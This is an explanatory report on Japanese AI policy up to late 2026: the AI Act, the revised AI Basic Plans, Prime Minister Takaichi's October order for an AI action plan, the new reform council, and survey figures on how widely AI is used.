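# Japan's October 2026 order for an action plan to spread the use of AI

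## Japan's AI law, AI plans and growth strategy before October 2026

On 1 October 2026 Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister since October 2025, told three of her ministers to produce an action plan by the end of the year to speed up the use of artificial intelligence (AI). She also told them to describe in concrete terms a society that runs on AI, and to set out principles for changing the country's rules to suit it. The order followed a national AI law, two versions of a government AI plan and an economic programme that relies on domestic investment for growth. Those documents already contained much of what Takaichi asked for.

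### The AI Act

Japan's parliament passed the country's first AI law on 28 May 2025, under Takaichi's predecessor. Part of it took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September. Its official title, shortened to AI Act, refers to promoting the research, development and use of AI-related technology. The government had signalled a preference for strong regulation in early 2024, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls the law "innovation-first".

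The Cabinet Office, which runs AI policy day to day, explains in its slides *ＡＩ政策の現状* ("The State of AI Policy", 2026) that the law was needed because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and many Japanese people were uneasy about it. Far more of the act concerns the first problem than the second. Its stated purpose, in the English text from Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), is to promote AI research and use "comprehensively and systematically" and so improve people's lives and the economy. Article 3 lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible results of misuse, and makes transparency one of the remedies.

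Article 7 is the central provision for companies and covers any business that develops or provides AI products or uses AI in its own work. These businesses are to "endeavor" to make active use of AI and, more strongly, "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Under Article 13, the government writes guidelines for the proper development and use of AI. Under Article 16, it studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and uses the findings to give businesses guidance, advice and information.

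The AI Act has no penalty clause, no licensing scheme and no power to order a system off the market, so a company that ignores official advice faces no sanction under the act. It may still face one under the criminal code or the statutes for its industry. The Cabinet Office treats the act as a supplement to these existing laws. The text does not say whether the act covers foreign companies, but Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* reports that parliamentary debate made clear the government expects it to.

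The act also created the AI Strategic Headquarters, which is made up of the whole cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, and the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies. The Headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, the government's overall plan for AI, for the cabinet to adopt. It can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations.

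Article 4 of the AI law requires the national government to promote AI in its own offices, which gave a legal basis to the later promise to start with public administration. A supplementary clause commits the government to review the law as circumstances change, and ministers took up that review in autumn 2026.

### Takaichi's economic argument

On 4 November 2025, soon after taking office, Takaichi said the government would write a new growth strategy by the following summer and concentrate investment on 17 fields, including AI and shipbuilding (Jiji Press, *Japan to Draw Up New Growth Strategy Next Summer*, 2025). Six days later she chaired the first meeting of the Growth Strategy Council, which is made up of ministers, business leaders, economists and academics (Cabinet Secretariat, *令和７年第１回日本成長戦略会議議事要旨* [minutes of the first meeting], 2025).

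The case for the programme starts from three figures, which the Cabinet Office also uses to argue for AI. Companies' capital investment inside Japan has stayed between 80 and 90 trillion yen a year for three decades. The working-age population outside Tokyo has fallen by about a fifth, or some 15 million people, over the same period. Real wages per head have risen about 3% in thirty years, compared with roughly 50% in the United States.

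Of the three, Takaichi has chosen to push directly on investment. She argues that public money companies can count on for several years encourages private investment, and that this investment supports higher wages, which raise consumption and profits and lead companies to invest again. Her economy minister, Minoru Kiuchi (2026), described this in *経済財政運営の課題と今後の政策の方向性について* (slides on economic and fiscal policy) as a turn away from thinking that relies too heavily on the market. He said the aim was more jobs, higher incomes and a higher potential growth rate.

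The potential growth rate is the pace at which an economy's output can grow over the years with its workers and equipment in normal use, without shortages that push up prices. Actual growth can run above or below it for a while, for instance when households suddenly spend more. Economists usually split the potential rate into three parts:

potential growth ≈ productivity growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital) + (labour's share of income × growth in hours worked)

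Round numbers can illustrate Japan's difficulty. Suppose labour's share is two thirds and hours worked shrink by 0.6% a year. The last term then subtracts 0.4 percentage points from potential growth each year. With capital's share at one third, the stock of machines, buildings and software has to grow by 1.2% a year just to offset that. AI could in principle help with each term. It can do work that employers can't find people to do, the data centres and robots it needs count as investment, and it can raise productivity by getting more output from the same people and machines.

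The weak point in the argument is that companies may be investing little because they expect fewer customers at home, which is reasonable in a country with a shrinking population. A subsidy does little about that. The government had seen the problem. In a November 2025 paper, *総合経済対策に盛り込むべき重点施策* (priority measures for the economic package), the Cabinet Office told the ministers in charge of strategic fields such as AI and semiconductors, shipbuilding and quantum technology to work on demand as well as supply, and it named regulatory reform as a way to do so. Changing rules to create a market was therefore part of the growth programme almost a year before the October order.

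A draft of the growth strategy was ready on 30 June 2026. At that day's council meeting, which the Prime Minister's Office records in *日本成長戦略会議* (Japan Growth Strategy Council, June 2026), the head of Keidanren, the country's main business federation, announced a target of 250 trillion yen of domestic investment in fiscal 2040, up from an earlier 200 trillion. The new target is about three times the level at which investment had been stuck, if the two figures count the same spending. Takaichi could already point to real wages rising at about 2% a year and a third straight year of spring wage increases above 5%. She told ministers to expand existing plans for labour-saving investment in 12 industries and to prepare budgets that run over several years. The strategy covers 17 fields and eight cross-cutting issues. A five-year investment plan, the Japan Growth Strategy Execution Plan (the execution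 plan), was to follow at the end of 2026.

### The first AI Basic Plan and its early revision

The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. Its slogan was "Japan Rebooted" through "Trustworthy AI", and its stated goal was to make Japan the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. Its four headings were using AI, creating AI, making AI more trustworthy and working alongside AI. Under these, the government committed to checking existing regulations for obstacles to AI and examining who should be liable when AI causes an accident.

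The second plan followed in less than seven months. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office attributes the speed to AI's move from drafting documents in a chat window to "agentic" systems, which plan a task, carry it out, check the result and correct themselves. Officials also had in mind the danger of cyberattacks using models such as Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, which relays a Jiji Press report.

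That explanation is true but incomplete, because an early revision was already planned. On 19 December, four days before the cabinet adopted the first plan, Takaichi told the minister then responsible for AI, Kimi Onoda, to expand it by the summer with investment targets, reform of rules, training and a data strategy. The instruction appears at the start of a Cabinet Office discussion paper of April 2026, *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* ("Towards Revision of the AI Basic Plan"). Five working groups met on these subjects between 2 February and 30 March. The speed of the revision is therefore poor evidence that AI's progress alarmed ministers, although that progress probably did influence the new passages on agents and cyberattacks.

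The April paper records one opinion from the working groups that the extraordinary gains in AI performance of recent years would not continue. By July, the government was citing the speed of change as its reason for rewriting the plan.

Outsiders had little time to comment on the draft, which came out in mid-June. On 23 June the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (comments on the draft plan, 2026) that the comment period was shorter than a week. It asked for about a month and said it had made the same complaint about the guidelines under the AI Act. This is a fair objection to a plan meant to change how every organisation in the country works. The Headquarters approved the text on 10 July and the cabinet adopted it on 14 July.

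### What the second plan added

The new plan's subtitle is "Japan AI Transformation", and its central term is AX, short for AI transformation. The Cabinet Office defines AX as a change in which all organisations "fundamentally review decision-making and the conduct of operations on the premise of AI". The abbreviation is modelled on DX, which is commonly used in Japan for digital transformation.

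In a government office, an official who has a chatbot draft a letter is making ordinary use of AI. AX would mean rebuilding the whole procedure around a system that handles an application from arrival to draft decision, and changing the office's data, staffing and sign-off rules to match. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had made this distinction two months earlier in *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* ("AI White Paper 2.0", 2026), calling the first stage "Government AI" and the second "Government AX". The party also wanted to revisit rules on identity checks, liability, tax and social security that tacitly assume a human applicant or a human in charge.

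Under the heading of Japan AX, the government emphasised two kinds of technology. "Vertical AI" means AI for one industry or task. A developer takes a general model, trains it further on an industry's own data or connects it to that data, and builds it into the daily workflow. The Cabinet Office cites the example of a system from MUFG Bank and the Tokyo company Sakana AI for lending to Japanese businesses. The system organises information, runs financial simulations and drafts the internal document needed to approve a loan. The two companies have been testing it on real cases. "Physical AI" controls robots, vehicles or other machines. It uses sensor data about the surroundings to decide what the machine should do, and motors carry out the decision.

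Vertical AI in a factory or hospital builds up data on how skilled people there work, including things nobody has written down, and developers of physical AI can later use that data to train machines.

On 10 July the government named 19 fields for intensive support of vertical AI. These overlap with the growth strategy's 17 fields but are a separate set. *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (Jiji Press, 2026) lists all 19, including manufacturing, finance, nursing care, firefighting and space. For drug development, the government planned a shared institute where AI would conduct experiments on its own. For the police, it planned a system that would chart suspects' connections from masses of investigation files on loosely organised criminal groups.

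According to the April paper, Japan should specialise because rivals are years ahead in general-purpose models and have vastly larger budgets, so it is unlikely to win by copying them. Japan's factories, hospitals and building sites, however, are full of expertise that is not on the internet. People who favour the policy have raised two doubts about it. The Liberal Democratic Party concedes that general models may one day replace the specialised ones, leaving Japan only a limited time to profit from them. The other doubt is about data. One working-group member said that Japan had been discussing the subject for years and nothing had changed, and another said that workplaces see tidying up their data as a burden with no benefit to themselves. The government's reply was to let people use AI on untidy data first, in the hope that visible results would persuade them to tidy it.

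The second doubt seems more serious in the near term, because the plan depends on that data for both the specialised systems and the machines.

At the Headquarters meeting of 10 July, Takaichi said Japan AX would remake administration, industry and daily life, and would "start with administration" (Prime Minister's Office, *人工知能戦略本部* ["AI Strategic Headquarters"], 2026). The idea was for the state to build up working examples in its own offices, then in semi-public services such as medicine and education, and then in industry. The first steps in the plan are rules for AI agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps on someone's behalf) in government offices, wider use of Gennai, the state's generative AI service, and help for local governments to handle procedures entirely online.

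### The bodies involved

Several councils with similar names deal with AI, and the prime minister chairs two of them. The reform council in the table did not yet exist when Takaichi gave her order.

| Body | Start | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Strategic Headquarters | September 2025, under the AI Act | Prime minister (chair) and all other ministers | Drafts the AI Basic Plan and coordinates AI policy |
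| AI strategy panel | September 2025, by decision of the Headquarters | 16 people from industry, universities and elsewhere | Advises on the AI Basic Plan |
| Growth Strategy Council | November 2025 | Prime minister (chair), ministers, business leaders, economists, academics | Discusses the growth strategy and the execution plan |
| AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council (the reform council) | October 2026, by cabinet decision | Ministers and outside experts | Carries out the order of 1 October |
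| AI Safety Institute (AISI) | February 2024 | Technical staff, with support from ministries and research institutes | Develops methods for evaluating AI safety |

The same ministers sit on three of these bodies, and all three deal with AX. They differ mostly in what they produce. The Headquarters produces a plan required by law, while the Growth Strategy Council deals with investment and the reform council with rules and practice across ministries. When the reform council first met on 22 October, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said that questions left unresolved at the end of the year would be considered when the related plans were revised, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (the council's name, 2026). One of those plans is the AI Basic Plan, which the government intends to revise every year.

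### What was new in October

Takaichi's order, which the Prime Minister's Office published in *日本成長戦略会議* (Japan Growth Strategy Council, October 2026), had three parts, of which the picture of AX was the least new. On 10 July she had said the government would speed up work on showing, in concrete terms, a society that runs on trustworthy AI, and the order repeats that wording almost exactly. The plan of 14 July also included a commitment to set up a structure that would "design and promote the ideal form of AX across society". The October order added a deadline and put a minister, Furukawa, in charge, together with two colleagues, Akazawa and Nakatsuka.

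The government had already promised to review existing regulations, but the principles for the review were new. The first plan included only a general commitment to check them. By July this had become a "fundamental" review across ministries, with a promise to reorganise an existing council on digital reform and set up a team in the Cabinet Secretariat to coordinate the work. Neither plan had a common written standard for ministries to decide what to change. The closest forerunner to the principles is a proposal in the April paper that the Headquarters set the broad direction of reform and prompt each ministry to inspect its own rules.

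The newest part was the action plan, a separate document Takaichi wanted in order to speed up the work. The second AI Basic Plan already assigned dozens of measures to named ministries, but hardly any had a date, and many consisted only of a verb such as "promote" or "examine" and a subject area. The order does not make clear how many of the action plan's measures had to be new, so ministries could fill the plan with things they were already doing.

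On 30 June she had already asked ministers to prepare the multi-year budgets mentioned in the same speech. In October they became part of the execution plan, a separate document with the same year-end deadline.

She gave the order at the Growth Strategy Council, although the AI Act had set up the Headquarters for this kind of coordination. She told the council that putting advanced AI to use was "indispensable" to the growth strategy, and she listed AI with labour, money, electricity and management resources among the things the strategic fields needed in steady supply.

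## The order of 1 October 2026 and the council set up to carry it out

Takaichi gave the order on AI in two sentences of her speech closing the eighth meeting of the Growth Strategy Council. In the first, according to the text from the Prime Minister's Office, she calls the use of high-performance AI "indispensable". In the second, she asks for three things by the end of the year: the picture of AX built on trustworthy AI, the principles for changing rules, and the action plan.

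The action plan was meant to speed up *shakai jissō*, literally "social implementation". Japanese officials use the phrase for moving a technology from laboratories and trials into everyday work, so the plan is more about adopting AI than inventing it.

Toshiharu Furukawa was to lead on all three. He is digital minister and also holds the posts for AI strategy and for AI and digital reform. In July, Hisashi Matsumoto was still responsible for digital reform and Kimi Onoda for AI strategy. Takaichi told Furukawa to work with Ryosei Akazawa, the minister of economy, trade and industry, who is also responsible for putting AX into practice, and Hiroshi Nakatsuka, who is in charge of regulatory reform.

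She set no target for how many companies or public offices should be using AI by a given date. She also gave no budget for the action plan and no estimate of how much it would add to growth. She hinted at risk only by using the word "trustworthy".

### The rest of the speech

Most of what Takaichi said that day restated her case for using public money to encourage private investment. She added urgency by saying that the economy had reached a point where recent gains in wages and investment could either last or fade, while other countries were competing through large, long-term industrial policies.

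Takaichi raised AI while discussing what the strategic fields would need for that investment to go ahead. She began with the shortage of construction workers, ordering a cross-government forum under a deputy chief cabinet secretary, with a package of policies due by the end of the year. On finance and electricity, she only asked ministries to work faster. Construction and AI were the two needs for which she both named people in charge and set a deadline. The AI task was much wider than the construction task because it called for a description of a whole society and principles for changing its rules, but it had the same three-month deadline.

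She also asked Akazawa for ways to help companies shift resources into growing lines of business. Every ministry had to state who was responsible for each strategic field and cross-cutting issue. Ministers and their deputies were to visit the main investment projects and check that public support was giving value for money. She conceded that lasting growth in real wages would take some time, and promised to continue relief from high prices in the meantime.

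### Two plans with the same deadline

The action plan is easy to confuse with the execution plan. Both were due at the end of the year, Takaichi gave instructions on both in the same speech, and both Japanese names (*akushon puran* and *jikkō keikaku*) can be translated as "action plan".

The execution plan is about investment, and Economy Minister Minoru Kiuchi is responsible for compiling it. Takaichi wanted it to include targets and expected effects as well as budgets. The Growth Strategy Council discussed a draft of its main contents on 6 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the draft covered 62 products and technologies in the 17 strategic fields. Officials had sorted them into those that earn money now, those that should earn it later and those that matter for economic security. They chose priorities partly by their expected effect on the economy up to fiscal 2040. The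 news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports 16 priorities, including semiconductors, physical AI and shipbuilding, in *成長戦略の実行計画案、重点16項目を提示* ("Draft Execution Plan Presents 16 Priority Items", 2026).

The AI action plan was meant to get existing technology into use quickly, especially where workers are scarce. It would cover, for example, help for a small care provider that wants to use AI to write up its records, while public support for a new robot factory would fall under the execution plan.

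At the November meeting, Takaichi kept the two plans separate. After going through the execution plan, she listed four immediate problems on which ministries were already working together: construction capacity, finance for growing fields, power infrastructure and AX. She asked for quick-acting measures on all four. The plans do overlap on physical AI, which was a priority in the execution plan and also part of Akazawa's work on AX.

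### "Indispensable" and "accelerator"

One press account says Takaichi presented AI as an "accelerator" of Japan's economic growth. The earliest traceable use of the word is in a 3 October article by the Chinese news site Guancha, *高市要拿AI当日本经济“加速器”* ("Takaichi Wants AI as the 'Accelerator' of Japan's Economy", 2026). Guancha attributes the description to unnamed Japanese media. No Japanese original has turned up, so it is unknown who used the word first. The article's next paragraph correctly quotes the official word, "indispensable".

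The word may simply have come from the speech. Takaichi spoke of "accelerating" things five times: work on legislation, investment, ministries' plans for finance and electricity, the use of AI, and preparations for the end of the year. The sentence on AI referred to an action plan to accelerate the use of AI. She never said that AI would accelerate the economy, although a journalist summarising the speech could easily have reversed the phrase.

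AI could be indispensable to the growth strategy without accelerating growth. The strategy might fail without AI even if AI only filled jobs for which employers can't find people, which would stop growth from falling as the workforce shrinks. To accelerate growth, AI would have to push it above its present rate. Takaichi said in the speech that she wants a higher potential growth rate, but she expected it to come from public money drawing out private investment. Her stated claim about AI is therefore the weaker one, that it is indispensable, and evidence for that would not be enough to show that AI accelerates growth.

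### The council that came before

Takaichi did not mention a new council on 1 October, but her government had already decided to create one. On 7 July, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara told the last meeting of the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council that it would become the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council. The change followed an instruction Takaichi had given in June at a separate council on regulatory reform, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The October order gave the new council its first assignment.

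The old council dated from October 2023, when Fumio Kishida was prime minister, and met 14 times. It worked mainly on using digital technology to keep public services going with fewer people. Its last annual report covered medicine and nursing care, transport and infrastructure, working conditions, and public services including schools.

Some of this work concerned everyday paperwork. In the minutes of the July meeting (Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council, 2026), the education economist Makiko Nakamuro describes having to cut out copies of her identity-number card and paste them onto paper for the organisations that pay her fees. She had done this about 150 times in the previous year, sometimes for a fee of 1,000 yen. She thanked the Digital Agency for taking up her complaint and agreeing to push the procedure online.

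The new council was to have a wider remit. Jiji Press, in *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026), described its purpose as overhauling the legal frameworks for developing and using AI. Kihara described it more broadly, saying he wanted one body to be responsible for carrying out both AX and digital transformation, including digital reform of the administration and rule changes for an age of AI.

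"One body" was something of an overstatement. In the official summary of the old council's final report, *デジタル行財政改革取りまとめ2026 概要* ("Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Report 2026: Summary", 2026), the reform council is at the centre of the effort but shares it with the AI Strategic Headquarters and the council on regulatory reform, both of which continued to exist. The government planned to move the reform council's secretariat to the Digital Agency in September. Furukawa's agency would then prepare the meetings of a council he co-chaired.

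At the July meeting, one outgoing member, Katsuya Uenoyama of the AI company PKSHA Technology, warned against promoting AI for its own sake. He hoped the new council would define what kind of AI society Japan was aiming for. Takaichi's first request in October, for a picture of AX, is close to what he wanted.

### Members and mandate

The cabinet formally created the reform council on 20 October, nearly three weeks after the order. In a supplementary clause, it abolished the old council and transferred the matters that council had been considering to the new one. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), in *政府、AI・デジタル改革推進会議を設置* ("Government Sets Up AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council"), quotes the decision and lists who holds each position.

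Kihara and Furukawa are the two chairs. The cabinet listed 13 seats for ministers by post, and eight people fill them because several hold more than one post. Furukawa has three seats, one as chair and two of the four for vice-chairs. Akazawa and Nakatsuka each have a vice-chair's seat and an ordinary one. The remaining ministers are Kiuchi; Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama; Takashi Yamashita, who is in charge of reviewing the legal system; and Hisayuki Fujii, who has two seats, as minister for internal affairs and for regional strategy. The prime minister is not a member.

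The ministers of health and of land and transport have no permanent seat either. This is a little odd, since medical care, nursing care, transport and construction are among the industries where the government most wants AI adopted quickly. The chairs can invite other ministers when they see a need, and the health minister attended the first meeting. Still, a minister who attends by invitation has less reason to treat the council's work as their own.

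The chairs also appointed ten outside experts:

- **From industry:** Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, Yumie Kubota of the robot maker Yaskawa Electric, and Akio Yamaguchi, who chairs IBM Japan and heads the business association Keizai Doyukai.
- **From local government:** the governor of Yamaguchi prefecture, Tsugumasa Muraoka, and the mayor of Yamagata city, Takahiro Sato.
- **From universities:** Nakamuro, the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo, the legal scholars George Shishido and Emiko Maruyama, and Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University's graduate school of media and governance.

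Muraoka, Sato, Shishido and Nakamuro had all taken part in the old council's final meeting, so the new council had members who knew about some of the earlier promises. In July, for instance, Sato had complained that replacing the school tablets pupils had received under a national programme would cost his city about 1.5 billion yen instead of 800 million, while the national subsidy had barely changed. No trade union or consumer group is on the list, although Maruyama specialises in consumer law.

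In the decision, the cabinet cited rapid population decline, economic growth and the need to maintain public services as reasons for the council. It told the council to review rules and how officials apply them, consider what AI and digital infrastructure the country needs, and put AX and digital transformation into practice. The council was to do all of this "on the premise of minimising risks from AI".

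The sensible reading of that condition is that risks should be as low as they can be while AI is in wide use. The cabinet can't have meant that AI should be avoided, though that would be the surest way to minimise its risks, because the same sentence calls for "thorough" use of AI. The cabinet neither named a person or body to decide how low is low enough nor supplied a test, and none of the council's three tasks is specifically about risk. Critics of a particular measure could cite the condition, but it is hard to see how it could stop the measure.

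The chairs were more exact about openness. As a general rule, the council publishes the papers it hands out. It also publishes its minutes, though the chairs may hold back part of them when they think it especially necessary. As Akinai points out, the chairs chose the word for a full record (*gijiroku*) over that for a summary (*giji yōshi*), which is all that some government meetings release. With a full record, outsiders can check which expert asked for a change and whether a minister answered.

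### The first meeting

The reform council first met on 22 October, from 4:20 to 4:50 p.m. Nine of the ten experts attended, three of them online, and all nine spoke. Several ministers also gave reports, so the experts had under three and a half minutes each on average. Four experts had also sent written papers. Reporters were present only for Kihara's closing remarks, so the minutes are the main public record of the discussion. The Digital Agency released them on 2 November, and Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarises them in *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明* ("Minutes of AI Reform Council's First Meeting Show What Nine Experts Said", 2026). The experts' subjects ranged from contracts made by AI agents to the price of software licences for town halls.

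Furukawa had submitted a discussion paper, which Akinai describes in *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合* ("AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council Holds First Meeting", 2026). It starts from the view that Japan faces a structural shortage of supply: with fewer workers, the country can't go on producing goods and services in the present way. Reform must therefore go beyond efficiency and "remake the supply structure of Japanese society itself". Furukawa divided the work into five issues:

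1. The picture of AX should let citizens and workers see what will have changed for them by 2030, such as public support that arrives without an application.
2. Ministries should revise their rules according to new AI and digital reform principles (the reform principles), which build on an earlier set of principles for digital reform.
3. To speed up the use of AI, the government should prepare short-term measures by the end of the year for small businesses and for industries with severe labour shortages.
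4. Stronger AI governance calls for a review of the AI Act and related laws, and possibly for a system through which the government assesses what advanced AI can do.
5. Some obstacles are common to every field, including data that machines can't read, the need for shared ways to identify AI agents and limit their powers, and local governments with a single IT officer.

Furukawa included a chart based on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to show how quickly AI was improving. It shows how long a human expert would need for the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own four times out of five. This time was about one second in 2019, about one minute in 2023 and about three hours in 2026. According to the paper, it doubles roughly every seven months.

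Judging by these round numbers, progress seems to have sped up. Going from one second to one minute in four years took about six doublings, or one every eight months. Going from one minute to three hours in three years took seven and a half, or one every five months. The difference in pace matters for ministers who have to describe 2030. If task length doubles every seven months from 2026, it reaches about 350 hours in 2030, or two months of full-time work. If it doubles every five months, it passes 2,000 hours, which is more than many people work in a year. Neither extrapolation is a forecast, and a long task on a test is not the same as a job. But an office designed around the lower figure could look quite different from one designed around the higher.

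### Who had to deliver what

Kihara closed the meeting by dividing the work among four ministers. The table follows the text of his remarks from the Prime Minister's Office.

| Minister | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Furukawa | Picture of AX in 2030, covering administration, industry and daily life | End of 2026 |
| Furukawa | Reform principles | End of 2026 |
| Akazawa | Action plan of quick-acting measures | End of 2026 |
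| Akazawa, with Furukawa | Measures to secure Japan's strengths in physical AI and AI robots | None given |
| Furukawa | Review of the AI Act and related laws; a stronger AISI | None given |
| Furukawa and Nakatsuka | Changes to rules for the "best mix" of AI and people | "Promptly" |
| Furukawa and Nakatsuka, with Yamashita | New check on ministries' reviews of "analogue" rules, such as those that require paper | None given |
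| Furukawa, with other ministers | AX in public and semi-public services, starting with self-driving vehicles | Step by step |

Only the three items from Takaichi's order had a firm date. On 1 October Furukawa was to produce the action plan with help from Akazawa, but three weeks later it was Akazawa's job. The change makes sense if the aim is to reach small companies and short-staffed industries, because the economy ministry deals with businesses every day and the Digital Agency mostly deals with other parts of government. It also meant that one minister would write the measures and another would write the principles for changing the rules around them.

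Kihara also narrowed the plan's purpose, saying it should take effect quickly, ease the labour shortage and help achieve the growth strategy. A ministry with about two months to write such a plan has a strong incentive to choose measures that don't require new laws.

He also introduced the term "interim report" for the document that would bring together the three items, none of which Takaichi had called provisional. The change lowered the standard a little, since an interim report can leave things open and still count as finished. This was probably realistic, because the council drew up its results on 7 December, less than seven weeks after it first met.

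AI governance was not a year-end priority. Kihara put it among the questions left for after the New Year, and the government was aiming for decisions around June 2027. The cabinet had made low risk a premise of the whole effort, yet the measures to increase AI use were due first. One argument for this sequence is that reviewing the AI Act takes longer than drawing up a list of support measures, and existing laws still apply in the meantime.

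The review could begin before January. Furukawa told the meeting that a working group under the AI strategy panel would consider the AI Act and related laws. He also announced an expert panel under the reform council (the reform panel), which would study how rules that reserve work for licensed professionals apply to AI, and who is responsible when an AI agent acts for someone.

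## How much AI Japan was using, and what it was expected to add to growth

On 26 October, four days after the reform council's first meeting, the AI strategy panel met to discuss the picture of AX. Cabinet Office officials told the panel that Japan was behind other countries even in introducing AI, especially in certain industries. Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes their evidence in *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* ("AI Strategy Panel Shown Draft Picture of AX in 2030", 2026).

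### Use by industry and occupation

The officials' main source was a web survey by the company InfoCom Research, which asked 96,156 workers across Japan in July 2025 how their employers were using generative AI. The Cabinet Office counted an employer as using it if the worker said that the whole company or particular departments had introduced it, that only staff who wanted it were using it, or that the employer was still testing it.

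| Industry | Workers reporting use or trials |
|---|---|
| Information and communications | 46.8% |
| Finance | 38.5% |
| Energy | 32.3% |
| Manufacturing | 30.5% |
| Public administration | 25.6% |
| Education | 20.6% |
| Construction | 17.7% |
| Logistics and transport | 12.4% |
| Health, care and welfare | 8.9% |

The percentages include trials, so a hospital where three people are trying out a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has given one to every employee. They don't show how often people use AI, what they use it for or whether it helps. They also leave out older kinds of AI, such as systems that inspect parts on a production line. Because they cover only Japan, they can't support the officials' claim that Japan is behind other countries.

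The ranking is still believable, because generative AI mostly handles text and workers in the industries at the bottom of the table spend much of the day lifting, driving and building.

Officials also showed the panel a comparison of AI use by occupation, which the economy ministry had prepared from the Japan AI Index, a project of Yutaka Matsuo's laboratory at the University of Tokyo. The comparison used anonymised statistics on the use of Anthropic's Claude as of February 2026. Japan's use of Claude was above the world average in computing, mathematics and office work, and below it in architecture and engineering, transport and food service.

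The Cabinet Office cautioned that these figures don't directly show how widely people use AI in general, or how it affects productivity. They cover only Claude, so a haulage company that uses a rival's model would not appear in them. If the figures are shares of all Japanese use of Claude, heavy use by programmers would also lower the drivers' share, even if Japanese drivers used Claude as much as drivers elsewhere.

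A working group under the panel is supposed to find better metrics for the AI Basic Plan by March 2027. Its six members, who include Matsuo, are to consider how to measure AI's contribution to changing work and organisations, and whether to track public and private investment. Investment is much easier to measure, but high spending on AI doesn't prove that people are working differently.

### Higher figures from 2026

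The industry survey was 15 months old when the panel saw it, and use had grown a lot since. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications surveyed people and companies in January and February 2026 and published the results in July in *令和８年版情報通信白書* ("Information and Communications White Paper", 2026). In that survey, 58.8% of individuals had used generative AI at some point, up from 26.7% a year earlier and 9.1% the year before that.

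Part of the latest rise comes from a change in who was surveyed. The ministry included 15- to 19-year-olds for the first time, and 91.7% of them had used generative AI. It also surveyed equal numbers from each age group, so teenagers counted as much as people in their forties. Among people aged 20 and over, the group covered in earlier years, the figure was 52.2%, still almost double the previous result.

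In slides from the same month, the Cabinet Office gave Japan's rate as 9.1%, the oldest of these figures. It also cited a Microsoft estimate that 22.5% of Japan's population was using generative AI in early 2026, which ranked the country 48th in the world but third for growth. Microsoft put China at 16.4%, behind Japan, whereas 93.6% of Chinese respondents in the ministry's survey had used generative AI. The ministry asked an online panel whether they had ever used it, while Microsoft estimated everyday use across whole populations, so Japan's rank is hard to interpret without knowing the method behind it.

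The ministry's figure for companies using generative AI was 86.4%, up from 55.2%, compared with 90.9% in America. It is not directly comparable with the 8.9% for health and care, because the ministry surveyed 515 managers at companies that had at least ten employees and had already begun to digitalise. More than two thirds of these managers worked for large companies. A company counted as a user if it used generative AI for even one task, so a care provider whose head office used it to write up meetings would count even if none of its carers had ever used it.

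The ministry also asked managers how far AI had changed their companies' work, which is closer to what the government means by AX. The white paper's chapter on companies lists 14 kinds of work, from taking minutes to legal affairs. Depending on the kind of work, 6% to 12% of Japanese managers said their company had rebuilt the process around AI, compared with 16% to 26% of American managers. So Japanese companies had nearly caught up in using AI at all, but were well behind in reorganising work around it.

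About 46% of managers at small Japanese companies reported no organised effort to change work with AI, compared with 18% at large Japanese companies and 1% of all American managers. Data was another weak point, as the working groups on the AI Basic Plan had warned. Among companies making an organised effort, about a quarter in Japan had trained AI on their own data or connected it to that data, compared with more than half in the other three countries.

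About 62% of managers in Japan named greater efficiency as a possible effect of generative AI. Only 27% named relief from staff shortages, which is the main purpose of the action plan.

### Gennai

Takaichi had said in July that AX would start with administration, so government offices are a good place to look for early results. The Digital Agency began a large trial of Gennai in May 2026. The often-quoted figure of 180,000 employees is the agency's target. About 100,000 had access on 29 May, according to the news-summary site AiSeek in *政府AI「源内」、約18万人を対象に大規模実証を開始* ("Government AI Gennai Begins Large Trial", 2026). The trial runs until March 2027, and regular service is due to follow in the new fiscal year.

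On 20 October the agency began rolling out, ministry by ministry, a chat tool that lets employees make and run their own AI agents. Kanehiro Akinai reports in *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始* ("Gennai Begins Offering AI Agents", 2026) that a personal development space, the "Gennai workshop", was due around December. The agency published the service's safety rules, the "Gennai standard", at the same time as the chat tool.

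Local governments have made similar requests. At the reform council's first meeting, the mayor of Yamagata, Takahiro Sato, said licences, cloud services and security for AI were very expensive for a city and asked for a cheap system that municipalities could share. Governor Tsugumasa Muraoka of Yamaguchi wanted national safety standards for AI agents covering every stage from development to use, with people firmly in control. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports both requests, citing the minutes.

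On 30 October, the Digital Agency also released a prototype AI tool through Gennai to help officials draft ministers' answers to questions from members of parliament, a notoriously exhausting job. Officials often have only a short time to work out what a member is asking, find earlier answers and write a reply. The tool analyses the question, searches past answers, writes a draft, predicts follow-up questions and checks for contradictions, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun in *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援* ("AI Helps Draft Answers to Parliament", 2026). The full version was planned for the parliamentary session opening in January 2027.

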